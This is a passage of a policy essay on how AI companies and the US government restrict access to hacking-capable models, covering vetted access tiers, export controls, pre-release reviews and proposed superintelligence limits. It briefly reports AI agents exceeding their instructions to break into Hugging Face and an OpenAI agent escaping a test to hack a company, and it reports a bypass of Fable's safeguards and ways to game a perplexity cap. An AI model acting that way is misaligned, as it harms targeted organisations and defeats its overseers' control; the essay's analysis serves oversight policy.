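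Precise limits are also cruder. A cap of 1,000 people would block a justified search of 1,001 and permit an abusive search of 999. That crudeness is acceptable if legitimate uses near the limit are rare, but a serious drawback if they are common. A legislature is better placed than a supplier to make that judgement. If Congress wrote the two limits into law, they would bind every supplier, and a contract for "all lawful uses" would already include them.

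## Access tiers run by AI companies

Anthropic tried to hold the Pentagon to two outright bans, but for computer hacking, AI companies have mostly chosen managed access. A ban on hacking help would hurt defenders, who need the same skills as attackers. To find out whether a server flaw is dangerous, a security researcher may have to write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in, and a criminal would write much the same program. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore offer their most capable hacking models to vetted users and block many of the same requests from everyone else.

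### From application to withdrawal

OpenAI's rules for independent researchers, as they stood in November 2026, show how managed access works step by step:

1. The researcher buys an eligible plan, protects the account with a physical security key and passes an identity check. OpenAI warns that completing all this does not guarantee approval.
2. OpenAI may ask what defensive work the researcher plans to do. The researcher must agree to test only systems they own or have permission to test.
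3. OpenAI decides whether to admit the researcher and to which tier. A higher tier unlocks more permissive models.
4. OpenAI monitors use. It may limit access for customers who want it to keep none of their data, because it would then see less of what they do.
5. OpenAI can withdraw access. Existing users had until 1 October 2026 to meet the new account-security rules if they wanted to stay in the programme.

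The company can take the last two steps because it runs the model on computers it controls. Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that once people have downloaded a model's parameters, its developer can no longer monitor the model, update its safeguards or cut off a user.

Managed access resembles a licence more than a warrant. A judge approves one search, whereas OpenAI approves a user, who can then send thousands of requests without asking again. If the application takes ten hours and the user then sends 10,000 requests, the application adds 3.6 seconds of effort per request. In the earlier model, *e* is close to zero for each use, so the protection depends on whether the company rejects applicants who would misuse the model and detects any later misuse.

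Approved users still have to repeat one small step. They get the ordinary refusals until they switch the programme on, and in OpenAI's coding app it is off by default. The FBI adopted a similar default for its message searches in 2021, and the number of searches fell steeply. The effect on approved AI users is probably smaller, because they applied for the capability, but the default keeps the permissive setting out of work that doesn't need it.

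### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026. It acknowledged in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that a request to find flaws in code may come from its owner or an attacker, and that earlier restrictions had hindered honest users. By April it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its main model trained to refuse fewer security requests.

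An example in OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows what each level of access allowed in May. A user asks for a working exploit for a publicly known flaw. If the user has no special approval, GPT-5.5 refuses and offers safer help, such as a tool that checks for affected versions. For an approved user, the same model writes the exploit but will not try it on a live server. The more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber also prepares the live test. The request includes no proof that the user owns the server, so at the highest level OpenAI relies on its earlier vetting and the user's promise.

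In August, OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code and analysing malicious software, and Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks that test a system's defences. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models completed advanced requests, such as getting past a login or combining several flaws into one attack.

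| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary customers | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue removed the separate software that screens requests, but this made almost no difference to the result because the main model's own training still led it to refuse nearly all these requests. The large change came from training a different model and restricting who could use it. Blue may help much more with routine defensive work, which this test did not cover.

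OpenAI has since added a further level. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber went to a small group of approved Red customers on 5 November, with access for all Red customers due over the following weeks. In late November, OpenAI still required separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, and Blue customers got the ordinary refusals on the newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Blue, the tier OpenAI recommends to most defenders, therefore loosens restrictions only on somewhat older models.

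### Project Glasswing and Claude Fable

Anthropic began with a much smaller group when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It said it would not release the model to the public, because the model could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser and write working exploits for them. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar tool. Partners listed on the launch page include Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation.

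Project Glasswing had about 50 partners at first. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more. A US government order then interrupted access to the next version, Mythos 5, and more than 100 organisations were due to regain it by the end of the month, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026).

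On 9 June, Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class as Mythos. The system sends requests for help with certain high-risk work in cybersecurity or biology to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, said in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work might be rerouted too.

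Rerouting a request to a weaker model harms wrongly flagged users less than refusing it does. Suppose 1,000 people ask for help with security work and ten of them are attackers. A filter catches nine of the attackers, along with 200 honest users. A refusal would leave all 200 without help. If the weaker model can do 70 per cent of their work, rerouting leaves the equivalent of 60 users' work undone. The nine attackers also get the weaker model's help, so rerouting is safe only if that model can't do much harm or has good safeguards of its own.

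Anthropic has since widened access for professionals while keeping strict limits on its public models. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) invited security teams to apply for one of three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1, and acknowledged that the safeguards on its public models, including Fable 5.1, "block most cyber work". Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), an entry in a software directory, relays Anthropic's description of the two as the same underlying model, with cyber and biology safeguards only on Fable. Anyone who pays for Fable is therefore using a model that has the restricted skills, and only the safeguards prevent their use.

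### Where managed access becomes a ban

These programmes closely follow differential access, a scheme researchers proposed in 2025 to help defenders benefit more than attackers from AI hacking skills. A developer first grades the model's skills on a scale from none to those of a well-resourced state, and uses the highest grade in any area. The developer then considers which defenders matter most and which can keep the model secure, and chooses one of three approaches.

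| Approach | Who gets the capability | Position of other users | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Anyone, or as many defenders as possible | Few or no restrictions | An open-weight model |
| Manage access | Applicants who pass vetting, by tier | Friction, if they can apply | Daybreak Blue |
| Deny by default | A few selected defenders | Prohibition, in most cases | Mythos Preview in April |

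The scheme never bars everyone from using the model, though its most extreme form would limit use to the developer and governments. By the test used for other procedures, the same access rule can be friction for a large software company and a ban for a freelance researcher who cannot meet its conditions. In April, Anthropic chose the partners for Mythos Preview, and most organisations had no way to get it. After October, a security team could apply for its successor.

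OpenAI instead tightened access for individuals. In August, it described both Daybreak tiers as available to approved individuals. By November, it accepted applications for the Red tier only from organisations, with unspecified exceptions. Independent researchers who need GPT-5.6-Cyber now face a near-ban, however trustworthy they are.

Denying access by default also leaves defenders unprepared if an attacker steals the model or builds a similar one. Small water companies, schools and hospitals are the most exposed, because they are frequent targets and rarely have the staff to pass strict vetting or use the model safely. One remedy in the differential access scheme is for the holder of a dangerous model to test other organisations' defences and send them a list of weaknesses, without giving them access to the model.

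### Honest users whom the filters stop

Defenders say the refusals are an obstacle. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many of them faced high refusal rates across leading models. OpenAI has acknowledged that its filters can block legitimate defensive work, but neither source gives the share of legitimate requests that the filters block.

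The 1.5 per cent completion rate doesn't measure how much the filters harm honest users who have not applied, because OpenAI chose test requests that were more advanced and risky than what security staff ask on an ordinary day. OpenAI could instead take a sample of requests from approved users, whose work it has already judged legitimate, and run them through the filters that ordinary customers face. The share blocked would be a fair estimate of the harm.

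OpenAI also gave no count of rejected applicants or cancelled accounts in its February, April, May and August announcements. This gap matters for the same reason as the FBI's failure to record refused searches. If OpenAI admits 98 per cent of applicants, outsiders can't tell whether the requirements deterred unsuitable people from applying or its reviewers approve almost anyone.

### Keeping outsiders and agents under control

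A small group of outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview through a contractor on the day Anthropic announced the model, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). Anthropic said it had found no sign that the access reached its core systems, and the group reportedly did not use the model for attacks.

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, a security executive, who thought a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Counting organisations therefore understates the risk. Suppose each authorised person has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of letting an outsider in. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then 39 per cent with 5,000 people and 86 per cent with 20,000. A company that admits more defenders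 has to accept some leaks and rely on detecting them quickly. It can at least cut off a leaked account, which it could not do with a stolen copy of the model.

Vetting users also does not stop an honest user's agent from exceeding its instructions and attacking the wrong computer. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI was still investigating how its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved. The company now urges Daybreak customers to let a second system review an agent's riskier actions, and it says in *GPT‑6 Cyber* that it trained the newest model to stay within the limits that researchers set.

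### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The case for giving defenders a head start depends on their fixing flaws, but there is far better evidence that they find them. By June, Anthropic's first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. In November, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reported a critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so by its count only 4 per cent had been fixed.

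The true share is probably higher. Mozilla said in April that it had used Mythos Preview to find and patch 271 flaws in Firefox alone, more than the ledger's total for all software seven months later. The ledger must therefore leave out some repairs or group several flaws into one entry. Maintainers may also have received many of the reports too recently to act on them. Even so, thousands of reports have no recorded fix, which is a poor result given the head start.

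Fixing every flaw one model finds does not make a program safe from the next model. In November, Shao reported that researchers using GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox. Either the earlier search missed them or Mozilla had since added code that contained them. The researchers also wrote working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, 588 of them previously unknown. A July study with GPT-5.6 Sol had produced fewer than a fifth as many Linux exploits.

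These results strengthen the case for keeping such a model away from attackers, but also show how much work each new model creates for maintainers. Companies can pay for some of that work. Anthropic launched Glasswing with $100 million in credits for using its models but only $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Credits help people find flaws and draft patches, but the maintainers who have to check those patches may need money and staff more than credits.

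### Sellers as gatekeepers

Managed access gives AI companies power over an industry that they also sell to. In June, Axios described organisations spending two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Security firms such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were among the first partners. A smaller competitor without access might be unable to match their services, and if its application is refused, it has no court to appeal to. AI companies also have a commercial interest in restricting access, because a restricted product can attract attention and command high prices.

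In April, OpenAI argued that it was neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. It promised "clear, objective criteria" for access, such as identity checks, and said it would automate more of the decisions over time. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for organisations that protect essential services. This partly addresses the concern about customers who can't afford the best tools.

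The promise of objective criteria holds better for the lower tier than for the higher ones. An identity check has a fairly clear result. But OpenAI also considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which leaves much to OpenAI's judgement and tends to favour large, established firms. That preference may be justified, since a patch from a major software company protects millions of people, but OpenAI is still choosing who benefits.

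Competition limits each company's power over who gets access, but it also weakens the friction. Google now offers vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber restrictions through its Fairwind programme, so an applicant whom OpenAI and Anthropic reject can try a third company. Suppose each company independently rejects 30 per cent of honest applicants and admits 2 per cent of dishonest ones. If applicants try all three, only 2.7 per cent of honest applicants would be rejected by every company, but 5.9 per cent of dishonest ones would be admitted by at least one. The companies could admit fewer dishonest applicants by sharing the names of people they have caught, but a mistaken entry on a shared list would shut an honest researcher out of all three.

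An independent body could also make the access decisions. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to hand Glasswing to one that includes public-sector organisations, but has set no date. Toh and Jain go further and propose that national AI safety institutes or a standards body set the tiers and the conditions of access for all developers. They accept that companies can act faster on their own, but object that nobody then verifies the decisions. A public body would have less commercial interest in the result, but it would need enough staff to read the applications and could come under political pressure. For now, outside scrutiny focuses on the models. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the US and British government institutes that test AI so that they could evaluate its abilities and safeguards, but such tests do not show whether the company gives access to the right people.

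### How long the protection lasts

Access tiers protect the public only until attackers can get a comparable unrestricted model. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called this period a "defender's window". It ends when the first capable developer releases such a model without restrictions. Rivals that restrict their own models do not end it. In June, for example, Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reported that an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber had beaten Mythos 5 on one vulnerability test. But OpenAI had given that version to only about 30 partners, according to CyberMaterial, so Anthropic lost its lead on the test without any obvious gain for attackers.

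The research group Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws (*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). If the trend continued, ordinary leading models would catch up around November 2026. Open-weight models would take longer, because the best of them, which are Chinese, are some months behind the leading closed models. The exact lag depends on what is measured, so the table below uses three values. It adds the lag to Mythos's seven-month lead for exploiting flaws, but assumes no lead for finding them, because Epoch AI found the practical gain there unclear.

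| Assumed open-weight lag | Open-weight match at exploiting flaws | Open-weight match at finding flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | February 2027 | July 2026 |
| 6 months | May 2027 | October 2026 |
| 12 months | November 2027 | April 2027 |

With a lag of three to six months, the protection against AI-written exploits lasts ten to thirteen months from the announcement of Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave a similar forecast in June, when it warned that competitors might release comparable models without safety measures within six to twelve months, according to Leodex's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to 150 orgs ahead of IPO filing*. That would be between December 2026 and June 2027.

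These dates are rough. The period will be shorter if progress has sped up since Epoch AI drew its trend line, and longer if open-weight models do better on tests than in real attacks. Someone could also find a reliable way past Fable's safeguards, which would end the protection without any new model. The difference between the two columns is more informative than any single date. Restrictions on finding flaws may already have lost much of their value, while restrictions on writing exploits will probably stay useful for some months. If so, a company could reasonably relax its filters for code review first.

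Distillation could bring the dates forward, because a developer that trains on a stronger model's outputs can skip some of the work of catching up. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). The same month, OpenAI announced on its *Security* page that it had disrupted a coordinated distillation campaign.

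According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026), Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. The technique is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap between US and Chinese models had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Stopping distillation would lengthen the protective period considerably if the official is right, but if the other two are right, Chinese models would keep closing much of the gap anyway.

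Access tiers make it harder to distil hacking skills directly, because fewer people can collect the relevant outputs and the company monitors those who do. They do less to stop anyone distilling general programming ability, which millions of people can use through public models. That ability also helps with finding software flaws, so a developer could copy part of what makes Mythos dangerous without access to it.

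Defenders are unlikely to finish their repairs before the protection ends. Anthropic's ledger lists 217 fixes over about seven months, or 31 a month. Even at ten times that rate, clearing the other 4,866 reports would take until early 2028, later than any date in the table. The ledger omits some repairs, so the real backlog may be smaller, but new models keep adding to it. The head start will help most if maintainers fix the most dangerous flaws first.

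Each new model begins another period in which restricting access offers protection, at a higher level of skill. A company that never loosened its old restrictions would eventually hinder defenders from using abilities that any attacker could get by downloading an open-weight model. OpenAI's tiers partly avoid this problem. In late November, Daybreak Blue customers got fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, while the newer GPT-6.2 Sol required approval for Red. But OpenAI has not tied such changes to what open-weight models can do, which would be a better measure than a model's age of whether the friction still protects anyone.

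## Government licences, review periods and proposed bans on AI models

A government can override the access tiers that an AI company sets. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. Within hours, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

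### The letter of 12 June

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the requirement through an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a single company privately that certain transactions now need an export licence. The rule takes effect at once, without the public comment that usually comes before a new regulation. The department had often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. It had never used one to control access to an AI model, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls a licence requirement covering every foreign person worldwide unprecedented.

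Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One allows the government to impose interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other allows it to require a licence if an item might reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia. The letter also relied on the "deemed export" rule, under which giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

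The government acted after a company, reportedly Amazon, found a way past some of the safeguards that keep Fable users from Mythos's hacking skills. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the weakness was serious and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the weakness was narrow and exposed only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The letter gave no details of the danger, so outsiders had little evidence to judge which account was right.

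### A licence that nobody could use

On paper, the letter created friction only for foreign users. To comply without a shutdown, Anthropic would have had to identify every foreign national among its users, which it could not do from their locations. The letter barred a Canadian student in Ohio but not a permanent resident at the next desk. Many requests also come through other companies' software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* lists internal tools, autonomous agents and sales platforms that may pass on a foreign employee's request without showing who made it.

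Even a very good identity check would have left Anthropic at risk of breaching export law. If 100 million foreign nationals used Fable and a new check stopped 99.9 per cent of them, 100,000 would still get through, and each could put Anthropic in breach. Anthropic also had no time to build such a check, because the letter took effect the evening it arrived.

An American user therefore could not restore access by completing any step, so the order was a prohibition by the test used for other procedures. Foreign users depended on Anthropic getting a licence, but relief came through an exemption and then the withdrawal of the order. Companies regained access through negotiation, and nobody regained it through the licence procedure.

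The order lasted 18 days, nearly a quarter of the average time a version remained Anthropic's newest public model. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, with Fable 5.1 in between, so that average was about eleven weeks. A licensing office that needed 90 days for each decision would have taken longer than that.

A narrower order could have avoided the shutdown. Rozenshtein distinguishes controls on a model's parameters, on its dangerous outputs and on all access to it. A control on the parameters would not have affected ordinary users, because the parameters never leave Anthropic's servers. But it would have barred some of Anthropic's foreign staff from accessing them, possibly including people needed to repair the safeguards.

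### Exemption, withdrawal and conditions

On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 stayed restricted. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

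He withdrew the whole requirement on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists three things that Anthropic had agreed to do:

- look for security risks and deal with them;
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks these commitments. Anthropic also said it would give federal officials its most capable models to test before release. It plans to create a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for rating how serious a safeguard failure is. The scale could prevent another argument about whether a weakness is narrow or grave, but all three partners have commercial interests in how severely it rates Anthropic's models or their own.

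It is unclear what evidence satisfied the department. Lutnick wrote on 26 June that appropriate safeguards were in place, but Axios could not determine how Anthropic had addressed the original concern. The published conditions are mostly promises about future conduct, so they would show another company that received such a letter what to offer, but not what test its model had to pass.

The order also needed agreement from fewer officials than a licence would have. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review, according to S&P Global (2026). The department could therefore block all use of a model on its own, whereas a licence application to permit some use would normally also have gone to the State, Defense and Energy departments.

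### The dispute over the order

The main legal question is whether someone who sends a prompt to a model and reads the answer has received an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is doubtful, because the user never sees the parameters or the source code. Since 2009, the department's published advice has treated using software remotely as a service that falls outside export control. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the department lacked this power.

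The government's best reply is that access gives away some of the technology after all if a foreign developer can train its own model on Fable's answers, a practice called distillation. But the export rules exempt a program's machine-readable code from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By analogy, the possibility of distillation may not be enough to bring access under that rule. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the government withdrew the order a week later, so a court may never settle the question.

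Critics saw the order as another attack on a company already fighting the Pentagon in court. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, called it "cartoonish" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The government had not restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Anthropic said could do the same things. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its model as too dangerous to release. The theory that officials were only punishing Anthropic weakened on 26 June, when OpenAI said the government had asked it to limit its next model too.

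The order did have results, as Anthropic had reportedly refused to withdraw Fable voluntarily but less than three weeks later was promising to let officials test its models before release. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law with a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, responds to part of that demand. Its sponsors acted after an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and hacked a technology company, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

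### Thirty days of government access

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a less restrictive procedure. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with officials.

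The 30-day period comes before the release to partners, which may itself come weeks before the public release. A company that plans ahead can use the same period for its own tests and lose little time. The order sets no standard that a model must meet, gives officials no power to extend the period, and disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing". On paper, the default is therefore approval, as it is for an American gun buyer whose background check takes more than three days.

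An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days for review. Fortune reported that Trump cancelled a signing ceremony in May because he feared the order would make the United States lose its lead over China. According to Lawfare, calls from Sacks and other technology leaders had reportedly helped to stop the event, and one worry was that a voluntary review could become a licensing requirement. Within a month, Sacks was defending the export controls on Anthropic.

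Other critics thought the order was too weak. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, approved of its structure but wanted it to be mandatory. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the review will miss dangerous models if their developers decline to take part, if the definition is too narrow or if 30 days is too short. It adds that collecting sensitive details of many models in government systems would give attackers a new target. The test also covers only hacking, so it could miss a model whose knowledge of biology makes it dangerous.

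### Whether the review amounts to a licence

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the best evidence that the voluntary review works as a licence. On 26 June, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Chief executive Sam Altman said that officials had asked for this and that OpenAI had planned an open launch. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given a "green light" for the broad release, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Nothing in the executive order required OpenAI to wait for permission, but in practice the model stayed restricted until the government approved its broad release.

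The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the treatment of Anthropic served as a threat to every other developer. Kessler gave this argument some support in July, when a member of Congress asked him how the government could make the next company come forward. He answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the voluntary path. A similar conclusion had appeared three weeks earlier in *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours rapid technological progress.

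Defenders can point to the order's text and to the law. Before the letter to Anthropic, Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop any permit system that Congress had not authorised. But the government could do without permits by keeping the review voluntary and using export controls on anyone who declined, at least until a court ruled on that power.

Both cases predate the review framework, which the White House says it finished on 1 August. Officials were still improvising, and *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (RANE, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that this should not become the "long-term default". Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration, called the approach "almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS. A settled framework might be more predictable, or it might make the same pressure routine.

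The Trump administration has kept its AI testing framework secret. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit that the advocacy group Protect Democracy filed on 1 September to obtain it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and whether companies may share them with foreign governments. The administration was still refusing to release information in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

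Secrecy about the hacking test itself is easier to defend, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to fail them. That doesn't justify hiding the deadlines, the list of participating companies or the route for an appeal. Without those, outsiders couldn't tell whether the government was delaying a company for political reasons or because its model was unsafe.

### The White House accord

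On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers AI in general, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for the technology (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The signatories promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published the dates shown in the table after a meeting with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

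| Due by | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | A staff team that watches over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | An auditor from outside the company |
| End of December 2026 | A published timetable for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Basic company standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | A compliance review by independent board members (an aim, not a firm promise) |

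The controls are meant to keep models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They could therefore cover models that a company uses only internally, which a review before release would miss.

The commitments remain voluntary. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date is set for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who has not yet examined anything. Basu (2026) summarised part of the message to the industry as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

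Supporters can reasonably reply that six competitors agreed to outside audits in one day, while Congress has yet to pass a law on the subject. The White House is also considering making the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The audits' value will depend on what the auditors can see and whom they can tell. An auditor hired by an AI company could have the same blind spot as the Justice Department lawyers who missed the FBI's message filter, and may have no court to report to.

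### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligence, in the usual sense of AI that far exceeds human ability. It would also outlaw systems with listed "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). In addition, it would pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law.

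The proposed ban covers precursor traits because a ban on superintelligence alone might take effect too late. If a superintelligent system could escape its developer's control, prosecutors could do little by the time anyone proved it existed. Supporters can cite the OpenAI agent that escaped from its test in July as a sign that containment already fails with weaker models.

An earlier line also catches more harmless systems, which is the objection in Reason's headline. Suppose developers plan 100 systems, two of which would lead to superintelligence. A trait that appears early in development might identify both, along with 40 safe and useful systems. A trait that appears late might catch only five safe systems but miss one of the dangerous ones. By the break-even rule, the early trait is better only if the extra harm it prevents outweighs the loss of 35 more useful systems. People who think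 superintelligence could kill everyone will accept that loss more easily than people who think it is distant or controllable.

In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) a priority for the next Congress. This ban would affect fewer of today's products, but recursive self-improvement is hard to define. If a model writes 80 per cent of the code for its successor while people choose the experiments, it is unclear whether the model or its developers built the successor. A company could also keep a person nominally in charge, and that person might approve the model's suggestions as quickly as users approved a coding agent's commands. Sanders still favours the broader approach and called again for a pause and a ban in early December, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

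### Limits that safeguards could lift

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that both would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Their proposal is a staged, conditional prohibition, whereas the Sanders and Casar bill would forbid superintelligence outright.

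OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the word that actually comes next at each of *N* places in a text, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten scores 10, and one that gives it one in eight scores 8. Lower scores mean better predictions, so a limit would bar companies from going below a set score without proof of safeguards. An outsider could check this single number on a secret text, so the limit would leave much less room for argument than one on "dangerous capability".

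Jared Kaplan of Anthropic responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that using it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for completing tasks, which can make it better at programming or hacking without making it better at predicting text. A company that had reached the limit could therefore keep adding dangerous skills to its model without changing the model's score.

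This is a form of bypass, and it would be especially harmful if the limit diverted effort into training that perplexity doesn't capture. Adding tests of particular skills, such as hacking or AI research, would cover more of what perplexity misses, but it would also bring back some of the arguments about what to measure that a single number was supposed to avoid.

The companies would also have to agree on what counts as an adequate safeguard and who judges it. If each company judged its own safeguards, the limit would delay only those that found theirs inadequate, while competitors judging each other would have a reason to withhold approval. An independent body would avoid both problems, but it would need access to unreleased models and enough expertise to challenge the developers' judgment.

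### What would lift each restriction, and how companies could avoid it

| Measure | What triggers it | Who decides | What lifts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| June licence order | A security risk, as the Commerce Department judges it | The Commerce Secretary | A licence, an exemption or withdrawal |
| Access before release | A high score on a classified hacking test | The NSA's director | The end of the agreed period, on paper |
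| White House accord | A company's signature | The company and its board, with an auditor | The company's withdrawal |
| Superintelligence ban | Superintelligence or a precursor trait | Congress draws the line | Repeal or amendment |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | A model reaches an agreed level of ability | The participating companies, unless they appoint someone else | Proof of adequate safeguards |

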